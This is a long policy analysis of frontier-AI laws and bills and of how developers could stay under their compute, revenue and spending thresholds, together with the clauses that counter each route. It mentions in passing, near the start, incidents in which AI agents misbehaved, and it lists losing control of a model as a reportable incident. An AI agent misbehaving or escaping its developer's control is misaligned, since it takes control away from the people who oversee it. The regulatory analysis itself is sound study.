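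The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This trigger depends on danger rather than size, but it covers only frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a model below the 10^26 compute threshold. An official could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation but could not lower them.

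Neither proposal has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for federal testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

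Stricter proposals arrived at the end of the year, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed outside assessors but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
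- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Unlike the July bill, all three would leave stronger state laws in place. Their sponsors' announcements describe in general terms whom they are aimed at. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to "frontier labs", and Schiff's release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced" AI development. A licensing law needs an especially careful definition because developers have far more reason to stay below its line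 than below New York's compute line. A developer that crosses New York's line has to publish a report, while one that crosses a licensing line cannot release its model until the government agrees.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft, which Politico published in October. Outside evaluators would assess developers but could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would also override the three state laws, though after the leak Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that wording. In a July 2025 transparency proposal, Anthropic had suggested that lawmakers decide whom to cover using cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a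 year in research or capital spending.

The executive branch has moved furthest from a fixed number. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share frontier models with the government for security checks before release, and left an official to define "frontier model". Leaving the definition open mattered less while the arrangement was voluntary. But by December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. A definition that an official can settle later is hard to design around, but it gives developers little help in planning a training run that will take months.

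### How many models and firms are covered

Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is the closest figure to a current count of models over the states' threshold. Many of those models come from the same few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five in June 2026. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

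The more than 200 models that Epoch expects by the start of 2030 won't mean 200 regulated firms, since one developer may release several a year, but the number of firms is likely to grow as well. A rough calculation shows why. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At that rate:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

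At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, which together can cost more than the final run. But many companies that are not frontier labs can already afford $140 million, and the price falls as chips improve.

The heavier duties will spread more slowly. A company with a $140 million training budget may have far less than $500 million in revenue, so state laws would require it to file only the basic reports. The number of large frontier developers depends on how many firms reach that revenue as well as on how many can afford the compute.

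### Should the line be at 10^25?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover startups. The cost estimate gives him some support, because a well-funded startup can spend $14 million on a training run. Epoch AI estimates that the French startup Mistral crossed the threshold with Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Mistral was a young company, but it had raised about €1 billion by then, far more than a typical startup.

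A lower line would also give regulators more to do. By Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2028, a little over twice as many models will exceed 10^25 as will exceed 10^26. The extra models are manageable if developers only have to publish reports, but harder to handle if the government has to test each one before release. The Institute for Security and Technology expects one proposed system of checks to work only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

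One argument for a 10^25 threshold is that a 10^26 threshold misses models such as GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used just under 10^25 for pre-training, so even with ten times as much compute it would have been close to exempt under California's 10^26 threshold. As algorithms improve, a fixed 10^26 threshold will also miss more capable models, even as the total number of models above it rises.

A lower line is also harder to get under. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its compute by half to get under the states' line, which it might manage by training more efficiently, but by 95 percent to get under the EU's. Developers planning smaller runs would still be tempted to stay under the EU's line, but they would be further from the frontier.

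Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that depends on compute alone, as the EU's does. Under the state laws, a startup that crossed a 10^25 line would have to provide only a page of basic facts about its model and reports of serious incidents, because its low revenue would exempt it from the other duties. The FRONTIER Act likewise requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion. Concern for startups is therefore a good reason for a size test but a fairly weak one for keeping the compute line at 10^26. Regulators' limited capacity is a more serious problem, and it gets worse with every duty that requires the government to examine models itself. Lowering the compute line would also make a company's duties depend more on the revenue and spending tests, and a company can change those figures without changing its models.

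## How can a training-compute threshold be avoided, and what counters that?

A developer can get under a compute threshold by training less, by moving work to where the law does not count it, or by choosing a counting method that gives a lower total. California and New York have clauses against some of these moves, and the EU has more detailed rules. None of the three counts the compute a model uses after release.

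An invented model shows how the rules differ. It uses 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) on each token, and Company A trains it on 4 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion). By the usual formula:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Company A's first training stage uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below the states' threshold of 10^26 but far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Company A then adds reinforcement learning, which takes another 5 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The states' laws cover the model only if the reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold.

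### Stopping short

Company A could cut its reinforcement learning by a fifth and finish at exactly 10^26. The model would still be exempt, because the laws cover only models above that figure. The cut would reduce total training compute by about 1 percent, and users would be unlikely to notice.

California's law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer that has begun a large run therefore cannot put off its duties until the total passes 10^26. But the clause doesn't cover a developer that planned from the start to stop at 9.6 × 10^25. New York uses the same wording. Under an early version of its bill, printed by the New York State Assembly, anyone who "sets out to train" a model big enough to make them a large developer would have had to publish a safety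 protocol before training began. Legislators dropped that duty before passing the bill.

In the EU, a developer has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is under, the developer must keep tracking the total during training. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

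None of these rules penalizes a developer for stopping short, which is sensible when the result is a weaker model.

### Splitting the work into stages

Without a rule on later stages, Company A could call the first 9.6 × 10^25 operations "training" and the rest something else. California's law prevents this by adding the compute for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" to that of the first run, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Company A's model therefore counts as 1.01 × 10^26 operations and is covered. New York copied the clause in 2026, and the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that later training could now push a model over the threshold by itself.

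The clause works well because it applies regardless of why the developer divided the work. But what counts as "material" is still open to some argument, for example if a developer makes many small changes to a model after release.

The European Commission starts from the broader principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. Suppose a developer trains four models separately, using 3 × 10^25 operations on each, and averages their parameters to make a fifth. Under its rule for merged models, the Commission would count all four runs, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The state laws refer to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, so it is less clear that they would count all four.

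### Splitting it between companies

Company A could instead stop at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and sell the model to Company B, which adds the reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.01 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But California's duties fall on a "person" who has used that much compute, and arguably neither company has. On this reading, the law would cover the model but nobody would have to comply. The text also supports the reply a regulator could make, that the original run counts toward Company B's total because the law adds the compute from the original run and the reinforcement learning together.

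California adds together the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but it has no matching rule for their compute. Companies A and B could therefore make the same argument even if they had the same owner. New York's law handles this better by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would cover two companies that planned the handover together. California's list of definitions does not include "person".

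To deal with planned handovers, the EU rules also count work done on a developer's behalf as the developer's own, and they hold a company responsible for a model it commissions and sells under its own name.

### Building on someone else's model

Companies A and B may have no arrangement. Company B may have picked one of the many models that developers publish for anyone to download and modify. New York's wording on acting in concert would not apply in that case, and lawyers are cautious about the consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. Cooley warns that companies which retrain or materially modify a frontier model should check whether the law covers them.

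The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B's reinforcement learning uses far less than that, so Company B would not take on the duties of a model developer.

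If the company making the changes does not know the original model's total training compute and cannot estimate it, and the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of the EU's own threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Company B's 5 × 10^24 operations would exceed that, so it would have the full set of systemic-risk duties. Whether the EU regulates Company B can therefore depend on how much Company A has published about its training.

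The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But the fraction leaves a gap just below the EU line. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is over the line. The original developer never crossed the line and the second company added less than a third, so neither has systemic-risk duties based on compute alone. Three companies in succession could nearly double the original compute by each adding slightly less than a third of it.

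However, the one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still act on a smaller change. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third, and says it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

### Distillation

Distillation lowers the total far more than any of these moves. Suppose Company A uses its large model to write 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of text (15 trillion), then trains a new model with 7 × 10^10 parameters (70 billion) on that text:

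6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The small model took about a sixteenth of the large model's compute and is under both the state and EU thresholds. It will probably be weaker overall, but it may keep much of the large model's ability in the subjects the text covers.

New York's legislature tried to deal with this. The first version of its bill treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost to make. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied that clause only if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, which exempted people who train small models cheaply on a chatbot's answers. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speeds used in the previous section, the small model costs about $8.8 million and would have been above the $5 million floor.

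The clause still had several weaknesses:

- It applied only if the larger model was itself a frontier model, with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. The bill did not say whether reinforcement learning counted. If it did not, Company A's large model was under the line, and so the distillation clause did not apply to the small one.
- The law's duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $8.8 million distilling a rival's model would have had no duties.
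- It covered only "supervised" training of a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its model was not similar enough, or used reinforcement learning with the larger model as the judge.
- The floor was a fixed sum. If the price of compute fell by half, the same small model would cost $4.4 million and be exempt.

The 2026 amendment removed the clause by repealing the original article and replacing it with one that does not mention distillation. Cooley lists the removal among the changes that brought New York into line with California. The small model is now exempt under both laws. Company A still has duties for its large model, but its published safety framework only has to cover its frontier models.

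A rule on distillation is hard to get right. If the law added a large model's training to the total for each small model distilled from it, a laboratory that distilled ten small models from one model above the threshold would have eleven above it, some of them quite weak. The European Commission therefore does not count the larger model's training. But its guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat later work by the same developer as part of the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller versions of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models under the Act. The guidelines do not settle whether the same reasoning applies to systemic risk. If the Commission applied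 it, Company A's small model would be covered because the large one is.

### Synthetic data

The small model's total of 6.3 × 10^24 leaves out the work of writing its training text, known as synthetic data because a model produced it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the large model used:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this text if the text is not publicly accessible, and it also counts the compute for text that the developer generated and discarded. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count all 100. The table shows how these rules affect the small model.

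| What goes into the total | Total | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's training | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Its training, plus writing the text | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes, if the text is private |
| Its training, plus writing ten times as much text and keeping a tenth | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes, if the text is private |
| Its training, plus the large model's training | 1.1 × 10^26 | No, not the large model's training |

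So the EU would presume that the small model poses systemic risk, even though it doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. This partly makes up for the EU's lack of a distillation clause and is easier to apply than New York's test of "similar or equivalent capabilities".

A developer could also use the exception for public text to avoid the threshold. The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet. Company A could therefore bring its total back down to 6.3 × 10^24 by publishing its 15 trillion tokens before training on them. Few companies would want to do this, since their competitors could then train on the same text.

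A company that buys synthetic text from another developer may not know the size of the model that generated it, so it would have to estimate the compute used and record its assumptions. The California and New York laws do not mention synthetic data. They list what the compute total "shall include" without saying that the list is complete, so a regulator could argue that compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

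### Spending compute at use instead

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each answer, since that compute doesn't count as training. Company A's large model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, while its small one needs 1.4 × 10^11. For the same compute per answer, the small model can write nearly six times as many tokens of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose the best.

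Over time, running a model can take more computation than training it did, and the threshold doesn't count that use. If users generated a trillion tokens a day with the small model, the computation used to run it would exceed the 6.3 × 10^24 operations used to train it after 45 days.

*Beyond Training* (2026), by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, finds that none of the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary approach covers the compute a model uses when someone runs it. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a capability which normally takes 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough extra compute when it runs. The comparison between DeepSeek's two V4 models is firmer evidence, though the smaller one saved only about three-quarters of the larger one's pre-training compute and did not match it on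 every kind of task.

Replacing training compute with extra compute at use adds a cost to every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once. This approach therefore suits a company with a few demanding customers better than one with a popular free chatbot.

Including compute used after release in the legal total would be difficult. A developer knows its training compute before release, but later use depends on customers, so a harmless model could cross the threshold just by becoming popular. Customers can also improve a model by building it into an agent, a program that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and the developer may never see the result. The EU's definition counts only work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment".

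Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and finds that 15 of them rely on technology already in commercial service. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and are much less useful for models that people download and run on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems. Such controls could supplement a compute threshold, but a regulator could not use them to identify which models the threshold should have covered.

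### Choosing a favorable way to count

Two honest engineers can get different totals for the same training run. The European Commission accepts two main methods. One is based on the model and uses the formula above, or a more exact version of it. The other is based on the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

The last number in the hardware formula, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, is often an estimate. If Company A's chips achieved 40 percent, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. If the company estimates 38 percent, the total for the same run is 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the states' threshold.

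The Commission lets developers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the error is no more than 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer can therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith when the real total is 1.2 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training has finished, but it makes the EU's threshold less precise than it looks. The California and New York definitions specify neither a method nor a margin.

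Both sets of rules limit a developer's ability to lower its compute count by changing the type of numbers it uses. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer might want to count each of those operations as half an operation. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The state laws cover "integer or floating-point operations", so operations on whole numbers count too.

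The Commission also lets developers exclude some work from the count, including safety testing, the training of reward models (which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning), and calculations repeated only to save memory. A developer that classifies more of its work under these exclusions will report less compute. Some exclusions are sensible, since counting safety tests would give developers near the threshold a reason to run fewer of them.

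### When better engineering has the same effect

Suppose Company A, perhaps without any thought of the law, finds a training method that gives the same results with half the compute. Training its model now takes about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the state laws no longer cover it, although it is as capable as before.

AI laboratories regularly choose smaller training runs. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 largely to market pressure, since a larger one would have taken more time. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. By its figures, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes other laboratories doing the same. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said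 that a company wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a long and expensive run.

The EU rules do not count experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". A company can therefore use a lot of compute on experiments, apply what it learns to train a very capable model with little compute, and report a low total. Counting the experiments would be awkward, because the same lesson may improve every model the company makes afterwards. The guidelines do not cover cases where an AI system draws the lessons.

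To distinguish efficiency gains from gaming, a regulator would have to ask what the developer would have done without the law. A more efficient method saves money wherever the threshold is set. It is harder to find a reason other than the law for a company to stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations while the model was still improving and chips were available, or to pass the last stage of training to a sister company that does nothing else. Even then, the proof would probably have to come from internal documents, as it did with the AFL-CIO's 1996 memo about airtime in Illinois.

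The counting rules avoid this problem because they apply regardless of motive. For the same reason, they don't address efficiency gains. A rule that requires Company A to add its reinforcement learning to the total still leaves out the operations that a better method made unnecessary.

### Has anyone stayed under a line on purpose?

The published estimates do not show that any developer has avoided a training-compute threshold, but they are too rough to settle the question. The table gives some of Epoch AI's figures, which run to mid-2025.

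| Model | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10^25 | High precision, as the developer reported it |

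If developers were avoiding the states' threshold, an unusual number of models should appear just below 10^26. None of Epoch AI's numerical estimates falls between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. But the data end before California passed its law, when developers had little reason to stay below the threshold other than the reporting duty in President Biden's order. Several models are just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Epoch's list does not give figures for models below it.

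Newer data of the same kind would not help much, because the estimates are too imprecise to show a cluster of models just below 10^26. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations could easily appear at 4.4 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold.

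Public figures for 2026 models are scarcer still. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commentator estimates that one model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, was trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If this guess is roughly right, the developer would have had to cut the model's training compute by more than 90 percent to stay under the states' threshold. Staying under it would then appeal more to companies some way behind the leaders, because the leaders could gain more by distilling their largest models into small ones.

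Better evidence would have to come from developers, since regulators also depend on the figures that companies report. Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical check on those figures. A developer that notifies the European Commission has to give its estimate and explain how it was calculated. New York's basic report does not have to include the compute figure, and a developer below the threshold does not have to file the report. Counting rules cannot prevent a developer from evading the threshold by hiding a training run or misreporting its size.

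A regulator could check a developer's estimate of its training compute against the records cloud companies already keep for billing, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Those records would not cover a developer that owns its chips or rents from several companies. Meters built into the chips could cover those cases, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

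## How can revenue and spending cutoffs be avoided, and what counters that?

A developer that trains a model above the compute threshold can still avoid most of a law's duties by staying under its size test. In California, New York and Illinois, that test is revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A company can stay under it by selling nothing, by putting the model in a separate subsidiary, by growing quickly before the next year's test applies, or by counting its revenue in a favorable way. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, addresses several of these gaps. However, it only partly closes the gap for companies that sell nothing, and a drafting error may have reopened the one for subsidiaries.

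### Why not regulate the company instead?

Lawmakers add size tests largely because computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier. If prices halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years, and a law based on compute alone would start to cover fairly small firms. Critics made this objection to California's SB 1047, and legislators amended the bill to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute.

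That test still measured the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose measuring only the company. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor. One of their arguments is that training compute is a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

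Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A developer may guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together may be riskier than either alone. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

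Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would close most of the gaps in a compute threshold. A company that spends $2 billion and trains its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under the state laws, but this trigger would cover it.

An obvious way to avoid the trigger is to split the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for the debts of a sham company, labor law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that any attempt would be easy to spot. But avoidance can be easy to spot and still be lawful, as with the Yellowtail ad, whose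 purpose was clear to everyone. A statute that relies on a spending figure therefore needs its own clause on related companies.

A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models. The two authors concede that their approach might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They would still regulate the leading developers and spend heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

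Their $1 billion trigger is also less precise than it looks, because spending counts only if its "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad abilities comparable to human thinking. A company near the line could argue about which projects qualify. They offer the wording only as an illustration.

### A laboratory with no revenue

A company with little or no revenue could train a very large model without reaching any revenue cutoff. One commentator on the federal bills called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors valued the company at $32 billion the following year, before it had sold anything. Nothing suggests that Safe Superintelligence gave up revenue to escape regulation, as it had none when it started, before the state laws existed.

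The gap was widest in the June 2026 federal draft, which added a revenue threshold even for basic "frontier developers", as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The July bill removed that threshold. A hypothetical laboratory can illustrate how much this achieved. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has no revenue. Over the past 36 months it has spent $3 billion on AI development, including $1.7 billion in the last calendar year.

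| Law or proposal | Size test for the heavier duties | What the laboratory owes |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Basic duties |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Revenue above $500 million in a year, with a full exemption at $50 million or less | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Basic duties |
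| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | About $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending | Full duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Spending above $1 billion in a year | Full duties |

The laboratory has spent three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the "large" tier, but it does not meet the tier's revenue requirement, so it does not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or register with the government.

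A laboratory can avoid even some of the basic duties by keeping its model to itself. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must publish its report on a model before or when it deploys the model, and "deploy" means making it available to a third party. A laboratory that uses its model only internally therefore never has to publish a report on it. It would still have to report, within 72 hours, critical safety incidents such as losing control of the model or having its weights (the numbers that make up the model) stolen. But only developers in the large tier must regularly summarize the risks from internal use.

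The Commerce Secretary could still suspend the laboratory's model in an emergency, because that power covers internal use by any frontier developer. But the Secretary would first have to know about the danger. According to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, licensed outside assessors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire an assessor.

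The bill's revenue condition mostly exempts laboratories that sell little or nothing. Its threshold of $50 million over 36 months is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' figure. The spending test already protects startups, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not a small business. One argument for the revenue condition is that a model without customers can't fail in thousands of businesses at once. But the bill also requires reports on internal use, which reflects a concern about models that never reach customers.

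Anthropic's proposal avoids the problem by joining its two tests with "or". If Congress made the same change to the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer earning $17 million a year would need an annual audit no matter how little it had spent. To avoid that, Congress would also have to raise the revenue figure, or instead drop the revenue condition from the large tier and rely on spending.

A regulator might also be able to reach the laboratory by arguing that interest counts toward "gross revenues", which the bill does not define. If the laboratory keeps $2 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest, it receives $80 million a year. However, companies outside finance do not usually count interest as revenue.

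### Companies under the same owner

A large company could try to avoid a revenue cutoff by training its model in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The state laws therefore count affiliates' revenue too, much as election law makes affiliated political committees share one contribution limit. California's law includes control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

The FRONTIER Act also combines affiliates' revenue and spending, but its definition of an affiliate leaves out the word "directly". The definition covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by another entity in that way, or shares a controller with another entity in that way.

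Suppose an advertising company earns $20 billion a year and owns an AI subsidiary outright, with no company in between. Over the past 36 months, the subsidiary has trained a frontier model, earned $40 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI. California counts the parent's revenue, so the subsidiary is a large frontier developer there. Read literally, the federal bill does not make the parent an affiliate, because the parent controls the subsidiary directly. Only the subsidiary's own revenue would count, and since that is under $50 million, the subsidiary would owe only the basic duties. If the parent instead owned the subsidiary through a holding company, the parent's revenue would count.

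The omission of direct parents is almost certainly a drafting mistake. Trahan's office describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and gives no reason for the omission, and it would be odd to count a grandparent company but not a parent. A court might read the clause more broadly to avoid that result. But violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a company facing them would have good reason to insist on the literal text. Adopting California's phrase would resolve the question.

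Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, 2026, and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. It is not yet clear whether the revision changes the affiliate definition or the revenue condition.

The July bill also leaves "control" undefined. A draft statute by Ball sets it at 25 percent of the votes, so investors know where they stand but can avoid the threshold by stopping at 24.9 percent. The draft therefore adds two other tests: the right to appoint a majority of the governing body, and "otherwise exercising a controlling influence". The second test can cover an investor with 24.9 percent.

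No affiliate clause covers companies linked only by a contract. A developer could help its former employees start an independent company, license its methods to that company and buy access to the model it trains. New York's definition of "person", which includes a group acting in concert, might cover this arrangement. The federal bill has no such wording, but it requires a large developer to renew its registration by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model, so the government would at least learn of a sale.

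### Last year's revenue

A test based on the previous calendar year's revenue can miss the year in which a company grows fastest. Suppose a developer starts selling access to its first frontier model in January 2027 and takes in $100 million a month. By the end of June it has taken in $600 million, but the states treat it as a smaller developer until January 2028 because it had no revenue in 2026. By then it has taken in $1.2 billion, and its model has been in public use for a year.

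Companies near the line can also easily stay under it by delaying sales until the next year. A developer heading for $510 million in revenue in 2027 could move $15 million of sales from December to January. Its 2027 revenue would then be $495 million, and it would avoid the heavier duties throughout 2028.

The FRONTIER Act instead uses a developer's totals for the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. The developer with sales of $100 million a month would exceed the $50 million revenue threshold on February 1, 2027, eleven months before it counted as large under state law. If it had already spent $1 billion, it would then have 90 days to publish its framework, once the bill's first-year grace period had ended. Delaying a sale by a month would delay its duties by at most a month.

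Each payment stays in the total for three years, so a developer that stopped all AI spending could remain in the large tier for much of that time. This prevents a company from leaving the tier by cutting its spending for just one year, but it may also burden a firm that is really giving up AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deal with fast growth by counting planned spending. A company that spent $400 million last year and has budgeted $1.7 billion for this year would be covered from January. But a regulator has to find out what the company plans, and the company writes its own budget, so it could delay coverage by approving $900 million in January and the rest in the autumn.

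### What counts as revenue or spending

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the developer may count the whole price as revenue or only the part it receives. The difference can be large. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $70 billion. The next month, Axios corrected the figure in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

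The correction doesn't change OpenAI's duties, because the company is far above every cutoff. But the higher figure is 40 percent above the lower one. At that ratio, a developer with $600 million in revenue by the fuller method would have about $430 million by the other and fall below the states' cutoff.

Under US accounting standards, a developer selling through a cloud company generally counts the full price as revenue in its formal accounts only if it controls the service before the customer receives it. Deciding whether it does takes judgement, and the developer can change the result by rewriting its contract with the cloud company. A law could prevent this by stating that sales through partners count in full toward the revenue cutoff.

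The FRONTIER Act defines spending much more carefully. Suppose that within 36 months a developer pays $900 million for chips it expects to last five years and spends another $300 million on AI salaries and data. Accountants normally capitalize the chips, meaning they spread the cost over the chips' useful life. At $180 million a year, at most $540 million of the chip cost appears as an expense within the 36 months, so the total is at most $840 million, below the $1 billion test. The bill instead counts amounts "paid or incurred" however the company treats them in its accounts or tax returns, so the total is $1.2 billion.

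Ball's draft instead counts spending that standard US accounting rules recognize. Auditors may already have checked those figures, but a developer could argue that only each year's share of the chip cost counts. The spending must also be "predominantly" for frontier AI research and development, so a developer that used its chips 55 percent of the time to serve customers could try to exclude the whole $900 million.

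The federal bill counts costs "attributable" to AI development, which suggests dividing shared costs by use, but it does not specify how, which leaves developers some discretion. If the developer says that its chips spend 70 percent of their time serving customers, only $270 million of the chips' cost counts, and its total falls to $570 million. Records of chip use could test that claim, and a regulation could specify how to divide shared costs.

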